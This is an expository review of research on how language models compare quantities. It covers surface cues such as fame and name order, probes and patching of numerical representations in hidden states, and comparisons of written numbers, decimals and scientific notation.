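Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy, so the models made many mistakes that they could have avoided by using their own numbers. The smallest models barely beat guessing when they compared items. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy did not always rise with it. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but compared items less accurately. Better knowledge therefore cannot fully explain why larger models compare more accurately.

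Some of the gap may come from the method. Numerical accuracy uses the most confident of three answers, while pairwise accuracy averages over all 12 prompts, including those asking for the smaller item, on which most models do worse. Some answers contained several numbers, such as a year and a population, so the researchers kept the one nearest the true value, which can only raise numerical accuracy.

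### Popularity, order and co-occurrence

Lehmann and colleagues tested three surface features that might influence a model's choice instead. They measured popularity with QRank, a ranking based on page views. The more popular item is also the larger one in 68 per cent of country pairs and 61 per cent of river pairs, but only 50 per cent of building pairs. The figure for element pairs is 24 per cent, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are better known than heavy ones.

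Page views are an imperfect measure of how familiar a name is to a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models assign to each name. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two OLMo models' judgements of popularity match how often a name appears in their training text more closely than they match its popularity on Wikipedia. A study that relies on page views may therefore underestimate how closely models' judgements follow fame.

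Order of mention is easy to test, because every pair appears in both orders.

The last cue is co-occurrence, meaning how often a name appears near words such as "longest". The researchers estimated this from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. For rivers, they averaged the embeddings of "longest" and four other words for large things to get v⁺, and those of "shortest" and four other words for small things to get v⁻. The score for a river with embedding e is then:

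score = cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻)

The score is higher when the river's name is closer to the words for large things. The Mystic River (113 kilometres) scores higher than the Bega River (256 kilometres), so a model that followed this cue would get the pair wrong. Across the ten attributes, the cue gives the correct order for 50 to 68 per cent of pairs.

### The balanced subset

A cue that usually agrees with the truth can be mistaken for knowledge, as in the invented example about fame. The cues can also be hard to tell apart, since Mount Everest is both famous and often described as the tallest mountain.

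To separate them, Lehmann and colleagues gave each comparison four yes-or-no labels: whether the larger item is the more popular one, whether it comes first in the prompt, whether it has the higher co-occurrence score, and whether the model's own numbers put the pair in the right order. The four labels give 16 combinations, or cells. For each prompt wording, the researchers counted the comparisons in the smallest cell and drew the same number at random from every other cell.

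In the resulting subset, each cue points to the right answer half the time (it is balanced), whatever the other labels are (it is orthogonal). The subset is much smaller than the original data set. For Qwen3-32B, 3,872 of 18,322 river comparisons remained, but only 90 of 4,704 country comparisons. Because 90 comparisons cannot be divided equally among 16 cells, the country subset cannot be fully balanced.

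The researchers measured the effect of each label with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the label is "yes" / accuracy when the label is "no"

If a model is right in 60 per cent of comparisons when the larger item is more popular and in 50 per cent when it is less popular, the risk ratio for popularity is 1.2. A ratio of 1 means the label makes no difference. Some models prefer the first name and others the second, so for name order the researchers reported the ratio or its inverse, whichever was larger.

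| Label | Risk ratio | Pattern across model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B | The strongest surface cue in every model, and stronger than the model's own numbers in most small and mid-sized ones |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 | Present at every size |
| Co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 | Present at every size |
| Model's own numbers in the right order | About 1.5 for the largest models | Grows with size |

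Risk ratios are a poor way to compare models because they depend on each model's baseline accuracy. A rise in accuracy from 40 to 50 per cent gives a ratio of 1.25, while a rise from 80 to 90 per cent gives only 1.125. The ratios are safer for comparing cues within one model.

The evidence for the effect of order is also stronger because the researchers varied the order themselves and kept the rest of the prompt the same, so a change in the answer must come from the order. They could not vary popularity or co-occurrence in this way, so some property they did not measure, such as whether a city is a capital, could account for part of those effects. They calculated that even a fairly weak unmeasured factor might fully explain both.

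### Predicting choices from surface cues

Lehmann and colleagues then tried to predict each model's choices, right or wrong, without using numerical values for the attribute being compared. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each model, attribute and prompt wording, and tested it on comparisons not used to fit it. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The inputs here were whether the first item was more popular and whether it had the higher co-occurrence score. The constant term captured any general preference for the first or second name.

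The regression predicted between 59 per cent (Llama3-1B) and 70 per cent (OLMo2-7B) of choices on average. The researchers compared it with a simple rule, that the model always follows its own numbers. The regression predicted choices better than the rule for the smallest models and remained competitive for larger models, where the rule did better.

This comparison favours the surface cues, because the regression was fitted to the model's choices and could learn which position a model tends to choose under each wording, while the number rule was not fitted to anything. If a model named the first item 60 per cent of the time regardless of the question, the number rule would predict only 50 per cent of its choices and the regression would predict 60 per cent, even if popularity and co-occurrence had no effect. The figures for the two smallest models, 59 and 60 per cent, are no higher than that.

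The researchers also sorted every choice by whether it agreed with the model's numbers, with the regression, with both or with neither. Llama3-1B and OLMo2-1B agreed with the regression alone more often than with their numbers alone, and the larger models did the reverse. Choices that agreed only with the numbers were usually correct, while those that agreed only with the regression were usually wrong. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B made many choices that agreed only with the regression, which is why their good numbers did not help them more.

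Few choices agreed with neither the numbers nor the regression, and Lehmann and colleagues conclude that numbers and surface cues explain most of what the models do. This evidence is weaker than it appears because each question has only two possible answers. If the numbers and the regression agree on half the pairs, a model that chooses at random will disagree with both only a quarter of the time.

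When a choice matched both the model's numbers and the regression's prediction, the researchers repeated the question with the names swapped. Small and mid-sized models such as Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B often changed their answer as the regression predicted, which suggests that the order of the names had determined it. For almost all the models, the answer stayed the same in about 30 per cent of cases, although the regression now predicted the other item. These unchanged answers probably rest on the model's numbers, though many may be easy comparisons between very different values.

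### Testing cues and values together

A fairer test puts the values and the cues into the same regression. Chan and colleagues did this with three predictors: the ratio of the two names' mentions in the training text, the ratio of the two true values (both on logarithmic scales), and a constant term for position. They measured how much each predictor matters by removing it and checking how far the regression's accuracy fell.

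They applied this test to OLMo-2 models saved at different points in training. When comparing countries by area, the models with 1 and 7 billion weights came to choose by position, and the true areas never helped to predict their answers. The 13-billion model began to follow the true areas after about 1 trillion tokens of training text, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. By the end of this stage of training, the largest model chose the right country in both orders for 78.1 per cent of pairs and the wrong one in both orders for 9.1 per cent. Its answer changed with the order for the remaining 12.8 per cent.

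Chan and colleagues also tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, each asked in both directions. In the model's earliest saved version, the number of mentions was the best predictor of its answers for 15 of these 18 question types, including eight of the nine that ask for the smaller or earlier item, where the more famous name is usually wrong. This early version therefore seems to name the more famous item whichever way the question is asked, and not just to use fame as a sign of size.

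In another experiment, the researchers trained small models on text that included some correctly solved comparisons. They either kept the natural imbalance in how often the text mentioned famous and obscure countries or made the mentions roughly equal. With equal mentions, the models relied much less on fame early in training and learned to compare correctly sooner. This is evidence that uneven mentions cause the reliance on fame, at least in models with 163 million weights. The cause is less certain in large models, whose training text the researchers did not alter.

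Both studies found a strong effect of order in OLMo-2 7B, although Lehmann and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version and Chan and colleagues used the base model. The regression is still limited because it includes the true values rather than the ones the model has learned. A model that compared two wrong numbers would therefore appear not to be using values.

### When larger models follow their numbers

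Lehmann and colleagues next looked at the choices where the model's numbers and the surface cues disagreed. They compared the pairs where the model followed its numbers with those where it followed the cues, using a statistic called Cohen's d:

d = (mean for pairs decided by numbers − mean for pairs decided by cues) / typical standard deviation within the groups

They first applied it to the gap, on a logarithmic scale, between the two numbers the model had stated. For models with about 1 billion weights, d was 0.04, so the gap made almost no difference. For models with 32 billion weights, d was about 0.79, so these models followed their numbers mainly when the numbers were far apart. The largest models also followed their numbers more when those numbers were accurate and changed little between the three wordings.

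The researchers interpret this to mean that larger models use their numerical knowledge when it is reliable and fall back on surface cues when it is not. The researchers suggest this may be an early form of knowing what one knows.

A simpler explanation also fits the results. A model might add up all the evidence in the same way every time. Suppose it compares two rivers with this invented rule, choosing the first river if the score is above zero and the second otherwise:

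score = 2 × log₂(first length / second length) + 1

The 1 is a fixed bonus for coming first. The Danube is 2.3 times as long as the Rhine, so this model chooses the Danube in either order. If one river is only 10 per cent longer than the other, the bonus outweighs the difference in length and the model chooses whichever comes first. The model applies the same rule to every pair, although it would appear to use numbers for easy pairs and order for close ones. A larger model could show this pattern more clearly just by giving more weight to length.

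Inaccurate numbers could have a similar effect. If a model gives a different length each time it is asked, the length it states is a poor guide to the one it uses in a comparison. Lehmann and colleagues call this part of their analysis descriptive and do not claim that it identifies causes. It shows when a model's choices match its numbers, but not that the model decides which method to use.

### Reasoning before the answer

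The three Qwen3 models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. When Lehmann and colleagues allowed them up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points and internal consistency rose by nearly as much. In the balanced subset, the effects of all three surface cues became negligible for the models with 8 and 32 billion weights. For the 1.7-billion model, the effect of order shrank but remained large, and the effects of the other two cues changed little.

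Writing down both numbers did not make the models almost perfectly consistent. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning and found several reasons. Often the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. Sometimes it skipped the reasoning or ran out of tokens. It could also rely on the same cues as before. When asked whether the Breg or the Krka is shorter, Qwen3-32B considered that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls and that longer rivers can have more of them, and it correctly chose the Breg.

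Some of the inconsistency also comes from how it is measured. The measure compares the model's answers with numbers it gave without reasoning, which can differ from the numbers it uses when reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B put the Dragon's Breath pepper at 1 million on the Scoville scale of hotness and the Trinidad Scorpion Butch T at 1.4 million. When it reasoned about which was milder, it put Dragon's Breath at about 2.5 million, close to the true value of 2.48 million, and correctly chose the Trinidad Scorpion. This answer follows from the numbers in the reasoning, but it counts as inconsistent because Dragon's Breath was milder in the earlier numbers.

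### Looking for the values in hidden states

Lehmann and colleagues use "internal knowledge" to mean the numbers a model gives when asked for them, and they did not examine hidden states. A model that states both lengths correctly but chooses the wrong river has failed to use values it can produce in answer to another prompt. During the comparison, those values may have been present in the hidden states without affecting the choice, or the model may never have computed them. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

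#### Contrast-consistent ranking

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to find an order in hidden states. It builds on contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues developed to separate true statements from false ones without labelled examples. That method looks for a direction in the hidden states that puts each statement and its negation at opposite ends.

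Stoehr and colleagues adapted the idea to rankings. They put each item into a sentence such as "The size of China is", followed by a blank, and took the hidden state at the blank. They then trained a linear probe to give each item a score s between 0 and 1, without telling it any sizes. In one version, the penalty for two items A and B simplifies to:

penalty = max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|)

The margin m was 0.2, so the probe is penalised only if two scores are less than 0.2 apart. Another version, which compares three items at a time, worked best.

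The researchers tested the method on six collections of ranking tasks, including ranking rivers by length, adjectives by strength and product reviews by how favourable they are. For two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, the probe generally ranked items better than the models did when prompted. For MPT-7B, which has 7 billion weights, the two approaches performed more similarly.

The probe does not show which end of its scale means "large", so the researchers counted a ranking and its reverse as equally good. This raises the scores: a random ranking of four items, reversed whenever that helps, gets 69 per cent of pairs right on average. The prompted rankings were scored the same way, so the comparison between the two approaches is still fair.

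A more serious problem is that any direction that spreads the items out will satisfy the penalty, even if it tracks fame instead of size. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar objection to contrast-consistent search, arguing that it may find whichever feature is most prominent in the hidden states. Stoehr and colleagues replied that their method is less affected because it aims to rank items well, and that it also worked on ranking tasks left out of training. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a ranking tool, but it does not show that the probe has found size, because fame could also help to rank both rivers and cities.

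#### Values in comparison prompts

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) later tested whether models use scales like those in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* when they compare birth years, death years and latitudes. The researchers trained probes on known values and then altered the hidden states.

They removed the people and places whose values Llama 3 8B could not state, then asked it yes-or-no questions about the rest, such as whether one person was born before another. With the best of ten wordings, the model correctly answered 75.6 per cent of the questions about birth years, 74.8 per cent of those about death years and 56.0 per cent of those about latitudes. So it often failed to compare values that it could state correctly, as Lehmann and colleagues later found with other attributes.

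The values were nevertheless readable during the comparison. A linear method with five directions, applied to the hidden state at the last token of each name, accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in each attribute. The researchers then added the main direction to the hidden state of the second name. For birth and death years, this changed the answer much more often than adding a random direction did, though only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, the difference was small, so the value may be present even though the answer hardly depends on it.

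El-Shangiti and colleagues fitted their method only to comparisons that the model had answered correctly, so their results do not show whether the values were also present when the model chose wrongly. They also counted every change of answer, including changes that a later birth year should not produce, so a direction that made the second name more prominent might have passed the same test.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reviews this and related work and concludes that numerical information in hidden states sometimes affects behaviour. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) points out that El-Shangiti and colleagues did not address how a model combines two such values into one answer. Researchers have studied that question mostly with written numbers.

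## Comparing two written numbers

A prompt that contains two written numbers, such as 60 and 10, already contains their values. To compare them, a model has to work out from the digits how large each number is and then put the two in order. It does not have to recall facts about them, as it would for rivers or countries, so researchers can study the comparison without gaps in the model's knowledge complicating the results.

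*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* describes this process in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model. The prompt gives a worked example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model completed the sentence correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

### How the model finds the larger number

Qwen reads each digit as a separate token, so the hidden state at the 0 is the first that can reflect the whole of 60. By layer 13, the position of this hidden state along one direction, u, rises roughly as the logarithm of the number. The hidden states for different numbers form a curve, as they do for some other ordered quantities, but the researchers could control the comparison through u alone.

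The model then has to bring the two numbers together. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which each bring in information separately. One head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the last digit of the second, whatever the first number is. The hidden state there then contains the sum:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ is 60 and y₂ is 10. The functions f₁ and f₂ turn each number into a position on a scale, and v₁ and v₂ are the directions of the two scales. These directions are almost at right angles (their cosine similarity is −0.08), so the two parts can still be told apart after they are added. If both numbers were placed on the same scale in the same direction, the sum for 60 and 10 would be the same as for 10 and 60.

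Suppose, for simplicity, that both functions are logarithms to base 10. The pair (60, 10) then has coordinates (1.78, 1.00), and the pair (10, 60) has coordinates (1.00, 1.78). The first number is larger whenever the first coordinate exceeds the second, so a straight line through the plane separates the two answers.

Each neuron in a layer's feed-forward part computes one number from the hidden state and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, back to the hidden state. Some neurons in layer 14 compare the two written numbers only within a limited range of values, and others detect which range the written numbers are in. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. Their response is positive when the second written number is larger and negative otherwise, across the whole range. After this layer, one direction in the hidden state encodes which position holds the larger number, and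 the model then outputs the number in that position.

The researchers identified 12 neurons, six in each layer, that are important for this step. When they held these neurons at their earlier values, changing the two numbers' positions in the plane had much less effect on the answer.

With three numbers, the model makes a comparison as each number arrives. For 30, 70 and 50, the hidden state at 70 records that 70 is the largest so far, and the hidden state at 50 records that 50 is not. An attention head at the end of the prompt then collects these results. The researchers suggest that the model might look for the last number marked as the largest so far, which here is 70, but they have not confirmed this.

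### Why patching moves the position and not the value

The evidence comes from patching pairs of prompts that differ in one number. For example, the first prompt might ask about 60 and 10, and the second about 3 and 10. The researchers copy the first number's position along u from the first prompt into the second. In the simplified coordinates, this moves the second prompt from (0.48, 1.00) to (1.78, 1.00), so its first number now appears larger than its second.

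The model then answers 3 instead of the correct answer, 10. It does not answer 60, although the patched value came from 60. The patch changes which position wins, but the number written there is still 3. If the model passed the winning value forward and wrote it out, it would have answered 60.

The main experiments used two-digit numbers. With 99 and 61 as the source and 12 and 61 as the target, patching along u made the model answer 12. With 70 and 55 as the source and 33 and 55 as the target, it answered 33.

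Patching the whole hidden state at the last digit of the second number gives a clearer example. With a source of 55 and 70 and a target of 55 and 33, the model answered 30. The 3 is the first digit of 33, which the patch did not touch, and the 0 is the last digit of 70, whose hidden state the patch copied in. In another case, a source of 71 and 89 and a target of 71 and 52 produced 59. The model seems to choose the second position and then copy the digits there one by one, including the patched one.

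These mixed answers were common. After such patches, the answer began with the right digit in 98 per cent of cases but matched the whole target number in only 11.5 per cent. Patching only v₂, the direction that encodes the second number's size, gave the whole target number in 78.5 per cent. The hidden state therefore contains both the digits and the size of the number, and patching can change the size without changing the digits.

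The table shows how often each patch had the expected result, which was to make the model name the smaller number in the target prompt. Each figure comes from 400 examples that the researchers had not used to find the directions.

| Part replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | 94.0% | not tested |
| v₁, in the output of the copying head | 46.0% | 0% |
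| v₂, at the second number | 0% | 78.5% |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂ | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| The answer direction in layer 15 | 100% | 65.0% |

The zeros show that each direction affects only the number it encodes. The 65 per cent in the last row is for a direction that the researchers fitted only to cases where the first number changed.

Replacing only the hidden state's position along u at the first number worked far better than replacing the whole state, which produced an answer with the right first digit in only 7.2 per cent of cases. This result calls for caution because the researchers found u by searching for a direction that changes the answer in this way, and they acknowledge that such searches can find shortcuts that the model does not normally use. The attention head and the neurons are independent evidence for their account.

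The task is also narrow. The patching experiments used numbers with different first digits, so they cannot show whether the model uses the same directions to compare 61 with 68. The researchers asked the model only for the maximum. Asking for the minimum would help rule out the possibility that u makes a number more prominent, as in the example of Oslo and Madrid. The researchers claim only that changing these directions is enough to change the answer, since the model might have other ways to compare numbers.

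### Whether the size is there before the question

Every prompt in that study begins with "The maximum of", so the model may have worked out the sizes because the prompt required them. Neutral prompts are a better test of whether the model stores a representation of size.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into sentences such as "The number 60 is a quantity" and measured the distances between the resulting hidden states in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. He compared these distances with those on a linear scale, where 10 is as far from 20 as 110 is from 120, and on a logarithmic scale, where 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. He analysed the layers in the second half of each model, and the logarithmic scale fitted better in all of them. In the best layers of the Llama model, the rank correlation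 with the measured distances was between 0.93 and 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and between 0.51 and 0.69 for the linear scale.

The number of digits could produce part of this pattern, because 9 and 10 differ in length as well as size. But size on a logarithmic scale accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances, and the number of digits for 8 to 15 per cent. This is good evidence that models represent size when the prompt doesn't ask for a comparison, although it does call the number a quantity.

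The evidence that the models use this representation is weaker. Cacioli also asked them to compare amounts in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The Llama model's accuracy depended on the ratio between the two amounts, and it needed a difference of about 20 per cent to tell them apart reliably. Mistral's accuracy did not follow this pattern. Both models also represented durations and distances on logarithmic scales, but did no better than guessing when asked to compare two durations or two distances.

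Steering had its clearest effect in the early layers, where changes along the size direction mattered 4.1 times as much as changes in random directions. In the later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. The null result in the later layers is hard to interpret because Cacioli fitted the direction to just 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With so few points, a probe can fit perfectly at any layer, so the direction it found may not be the one the model uses.

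A model may also represent the scale in different directions for different tasks. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and sequence, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "A number bigger than two is three". In Qwen2.5-Math, the numbers kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another across tasks. But the arrangements for different tasks lay mostly in different directions, and their overlap was typically below 0.2 out of 1. After a linear transformation, the correlations between tasks were usually 0.80 to 0.90.

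A model may therefore represent the order of the numbers throughout, but do so differently when it is prompted to compare them. So the scale in neutral sentences and the direction u in Qwen may be different representations. No experiment described here has patched a size from a neutral sentence into a comparison.

### Digits on circles

Size is not the only thing that models represent about a number. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000 with no other text. They then trained a probe for each digit that predicts a point on a circle:

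digit t → (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The ten digits are spaced evenly around the circle, 36 degrees apart. In 375, the 7 in the tens place is at 252 degrees. The probe for each place reads the angle, and the researchers combine the resulting digits to reconstruct the number.

On numbers not used to train the probes, this method recovered every digit for 91 per cent of numbers in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Base 5 gave 67 and 72 per cent, and the other small bases gave at most 16 per cent. Placing all 2,000 numbers on one large circle recovered the exact number at most 1 per cent of the time. Recovering the digits is more surprising in Llama, which receives every number up to 999 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

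To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the hidden state to the opposite side of one digit's circle. This half-turn should add 5 to a digit below 5 and subtract 5 from any other, so changing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the expected number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit. In about half, the result was close, for example with the changed digit off by one. An intervention that treated the number as a point on a straight scale succeeded in less than 1 per cent of cases.

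These circles alone are not enough to determine which of two numbers is larger. The digits 9 and 0 are neighbours on a circle, so no single direction puts the digits in order from 0 to 9. A model with only this representation would have to work out the order of the digits and then give the hundreds priority over the tens.

Llama's errors suggest that it might do something like this. Levy and Geva asked it which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong on 6 per cent of pairs that differed in the units, 3 per cent in the tens and 8 per cent in the hundreds. If the model compared rough sizes, pairs such as 121 and 122 should have been the hardest and pairs such as 121 and 821 very easy.

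The two findings are compatible if hidden states contain several representations of the same number, which Levy and Geva allow for. Addition needs an exact value, but a comparison often needs only a rough one. The large circle's failure shows that the exact number is hard to read from it, but a scale far too coarse for arithmetic can still place 60 above 10. Qwen's mixed answers are consistent with this, since the model seemed to choose a position by size and then copy the digits. It is less clear whether Llama compares numbers by their size or their digits.

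### Numbers as strings

The characters 911 can be a quantity or a telephone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this ambiguity. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale of 0 to 1, then compared the ratings with two measures of distance.

The string distance is the smallest number of characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. The numerical distance is based on logarithms and, for positive numbers, comes to almost exactly:

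numerical distance = 1 − smaller number / larger number

The number 785 is closer to 685 as a string but closer to 791 as a number. Its string distance is 1 from 685 and 2 from 791, while its numerical distance is 0.127 from 685 and 0.008 from 791.

The researchers also changed the task framing by writing each number inside int( ) or str( ), which programmers use to mark a value as an integer or a string. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that each measure explains, averaged over the six models.

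| Framing | String distance alone | Numerical distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| int( ) | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| str( ) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The labels shift the ratings in the expected directions, but numerical distance and string distance both still influence them. Numerical distance explains more than string distance even when the prompt calls the numbers strings. Unusual number systems have a larger effect than the labels. Writing the numbers in base 4 makes string distance the better predictor for GPT-4o, at 0.43 against 0.30 for numerical distance.

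Marjieh and colleagues also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict each distance from the hidden state just before the rating. The numerical probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with string distance. The string probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with numerical distance and 0.65 with string distance. The probes read a token that comes after both numbers and the question about similarity, so the experiment shows that both kinds of distance are available when the model gives its rating, but not that the model represents them in other contexts.

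The question does not specify the kind of similarity, so rating 785 and 685 as similar is not a mistake. The researchers therefore added a task with a right answer. The model has to choose between two test tubes, with a compound at 685 and 791 parts per million, when the target is about 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 36.9 per cent of such cases, Llama-3.1-70B in 11.4 per cent and GPT-4o in 0.02 per cent. With five-digit numbers, these error rates rose to 47.0, 19.0 and 0.41 per cent.

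Marjieh and colleagues interpret the errors as a bias towards matching strings. That is plausible, but the 8-billion-parameter model was wrong 47 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it may simply be confused by five-digit numbers. Adding a third test tube, as far from the target as the wrong one but with different digits, would distinguish guessing from string matching.

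#### Decimals

The way two decimals are written can also suggest the wrong order. Some models answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, perhaps because 11 is larger than 9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to tokenization, since many models split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can make the same mistake even though it tokenizes each digit separately. In an example in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), the model reasons that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 because 11 is greater than 8.

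The prompt's format can also determine the answer. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" wrongly in its chat format, but always correctly when the question followed a plain "Q:". The numerals are identical in both prompts, so tokenization cannot fully explain the error. These examples come from small models and a single kind of question, but they show that success in one format does not guarantee success in another.

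### Mixed notation

Models find it harder to compare two numbers when they are written in different ways. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", where one number is in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation. The models were 100 per cent accurate when both numbers were in the same notation.

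The researchers measured performance on 1,600 mixed pairs in two ways. For the stated answer, they showed the model one solved example and then asked the question. For the probe, they gave the model only the question and used a linear classifier to predict which number is larger from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They had trained this classifier on 8,000 other pairs. They also fine-tuned the smaller models on the same 8,000 pairs.

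| Model | Stated answer | Probe | Stated answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
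| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The seven smaller models scored between 50 and 70 per cent when asked, while their probes all scored above 90 per cent. The researchers had no access to the hidden states of the GPT models, so they could not test whether the same gap exists in those models. Even GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were less accurate on close pairs, scoring 75 to 85 per cent when the numbers differed by less than about 7 per cent.

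Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to predict the size of each number on a logarithmic scale. In Mistral-7B, the typical error was about 2.3 per cent. With an error of that size, 570 could be read as anything from about 557 to 583, so the probe could not reliably place it below 580. Across the models, comparing two such readings was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15 per cent.

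A probe that works for one notation does not necessarily work for the other. In Mistral, a probe trained on ordinary notation explained only 56 per cent of the variation in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation explained 34 per cent of the variation in ordinary notation. A probe trained on both explained more than 99.8 per cent of the variation in each. So the hidden states contain a direction that gives the size in either notation, but the researchers found it only when they trained the probe on both.

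### Do the models know more than they can say?

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about numbers than their answers show. The probes are much more accurate than the answers, but the comparison is unequal because the probe was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs and the model was given one example.

Fine-tuning makes the comparison fairer. The average accuracy of the seven models' stated answers rose from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent, while the probes scored 96.4 per cent. The gap shrank from 39 points to 5, and the fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1 did better than the probe. This could support the claim, because the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to the attention part of each layer. If the hidden states already contain the answer, a small change may be enough for the model to use it. But training on 8,000 examples might instead have taught the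 models to compare the two notations in a new way.

The wording of the single example also affected the answers. Llama-2 always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer, and it switched positions when the researchers swapped the example's two numbers. Its score of about 50 per cent therefore reflects copying that position and does not measure how well it can compare numbers. All the models improved with more examples, up to five, but they still struggled with numbers that were close together.

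#### What the probe reads

A linear classifier can identify the larger number even if the model hasn't compared the two. Suppose the last hidden state contains the sizes of both numbers in separate directions, as in the plane that Qwen forms for 60 and 10. A probe that subtracts the second size from the first will give a positive result whenever the first number is larger, so the comparison happens in the probe. In Qwen, a straight line separates the two answers in this plane before the neurons have compared the numbers.

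Some evidence suggests that models do compare the two numbers. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much more accurate on close pairs than comparing the predicted sizes. It also did better than a probe that predicted the ratio of the two numbers from the same hidden state. The researchers infer that these models work out the order internally. But the classifier may also do better because it only has to learn where the boundary lies, while the other probes have to predict sizes or ratios across the whole range.

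The classifier may not need the overall sizes either. The researchers generated 1,400 pairs for each length from 2 to 9 digits. If both numbers in a pair have the same length and are otherwise random, their first digits differ in about eight pairs out of nine. A rule that picks the larger first digit and guesses when they are equal would be right in

8/9 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 94.4 per cent

of cases. Several of the probes score higher than this, but not by much, and two of them score about the same or lower. A text-only baseline with access to the first digits would show how much the hidden states add.

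#### Whether the model uses the information

Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether a model uses the information it represents. They found that, across the seven models, probe accuracy in the first three layers correlates with the accuracy of the stated answers. The most accurate probes are in much later layers, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest that information there may come too late to help. But seven models is a small sample, and models with better early representations could also be better at following the prompt.

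They looked for a causal link by adding the probe to the training. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the correct text. In their variant, the probe's errors counted as well, with a small weight:

total loss = text loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The average accuracy of the stated answers rose from 91.6 to 94.8 per cent. Accuracy rose in six models and fell in Llama-3.1, from 96.4 to 95.8 per cent. This suggests that improving the representation can help a model to answer. It does not show that the original models contained an answer they did not output, because the training changed both the representation and the answers. Patching the predicted order while the original model answers would be a more direct test.

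#### Numbers in scientific papers

The prompt "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" asks for the comparison before either number appears. Even if the probe does read the model's ordering of the two numbers, the model may have computed that ordering on demand. It may also have computed the numbers' sizes on demand, since the question has already made them relevant. High scores on these prompts therefore cannot show what a model represents when it reads numbers without being asked to compare them.

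Yuchi and colleagues ran a more neutral test on numbers from scientific papers, without asking the model to compare anything. They processed whole papers and trained probes on the last token of each number. In Mistral, the best probe explained about half of the variation in the numbers' size, compared with more than 99.8 per cent for the synthetic prompts. Its typical error was 19 per cent, so its estimate for 570 would often be below 480 or above 680.

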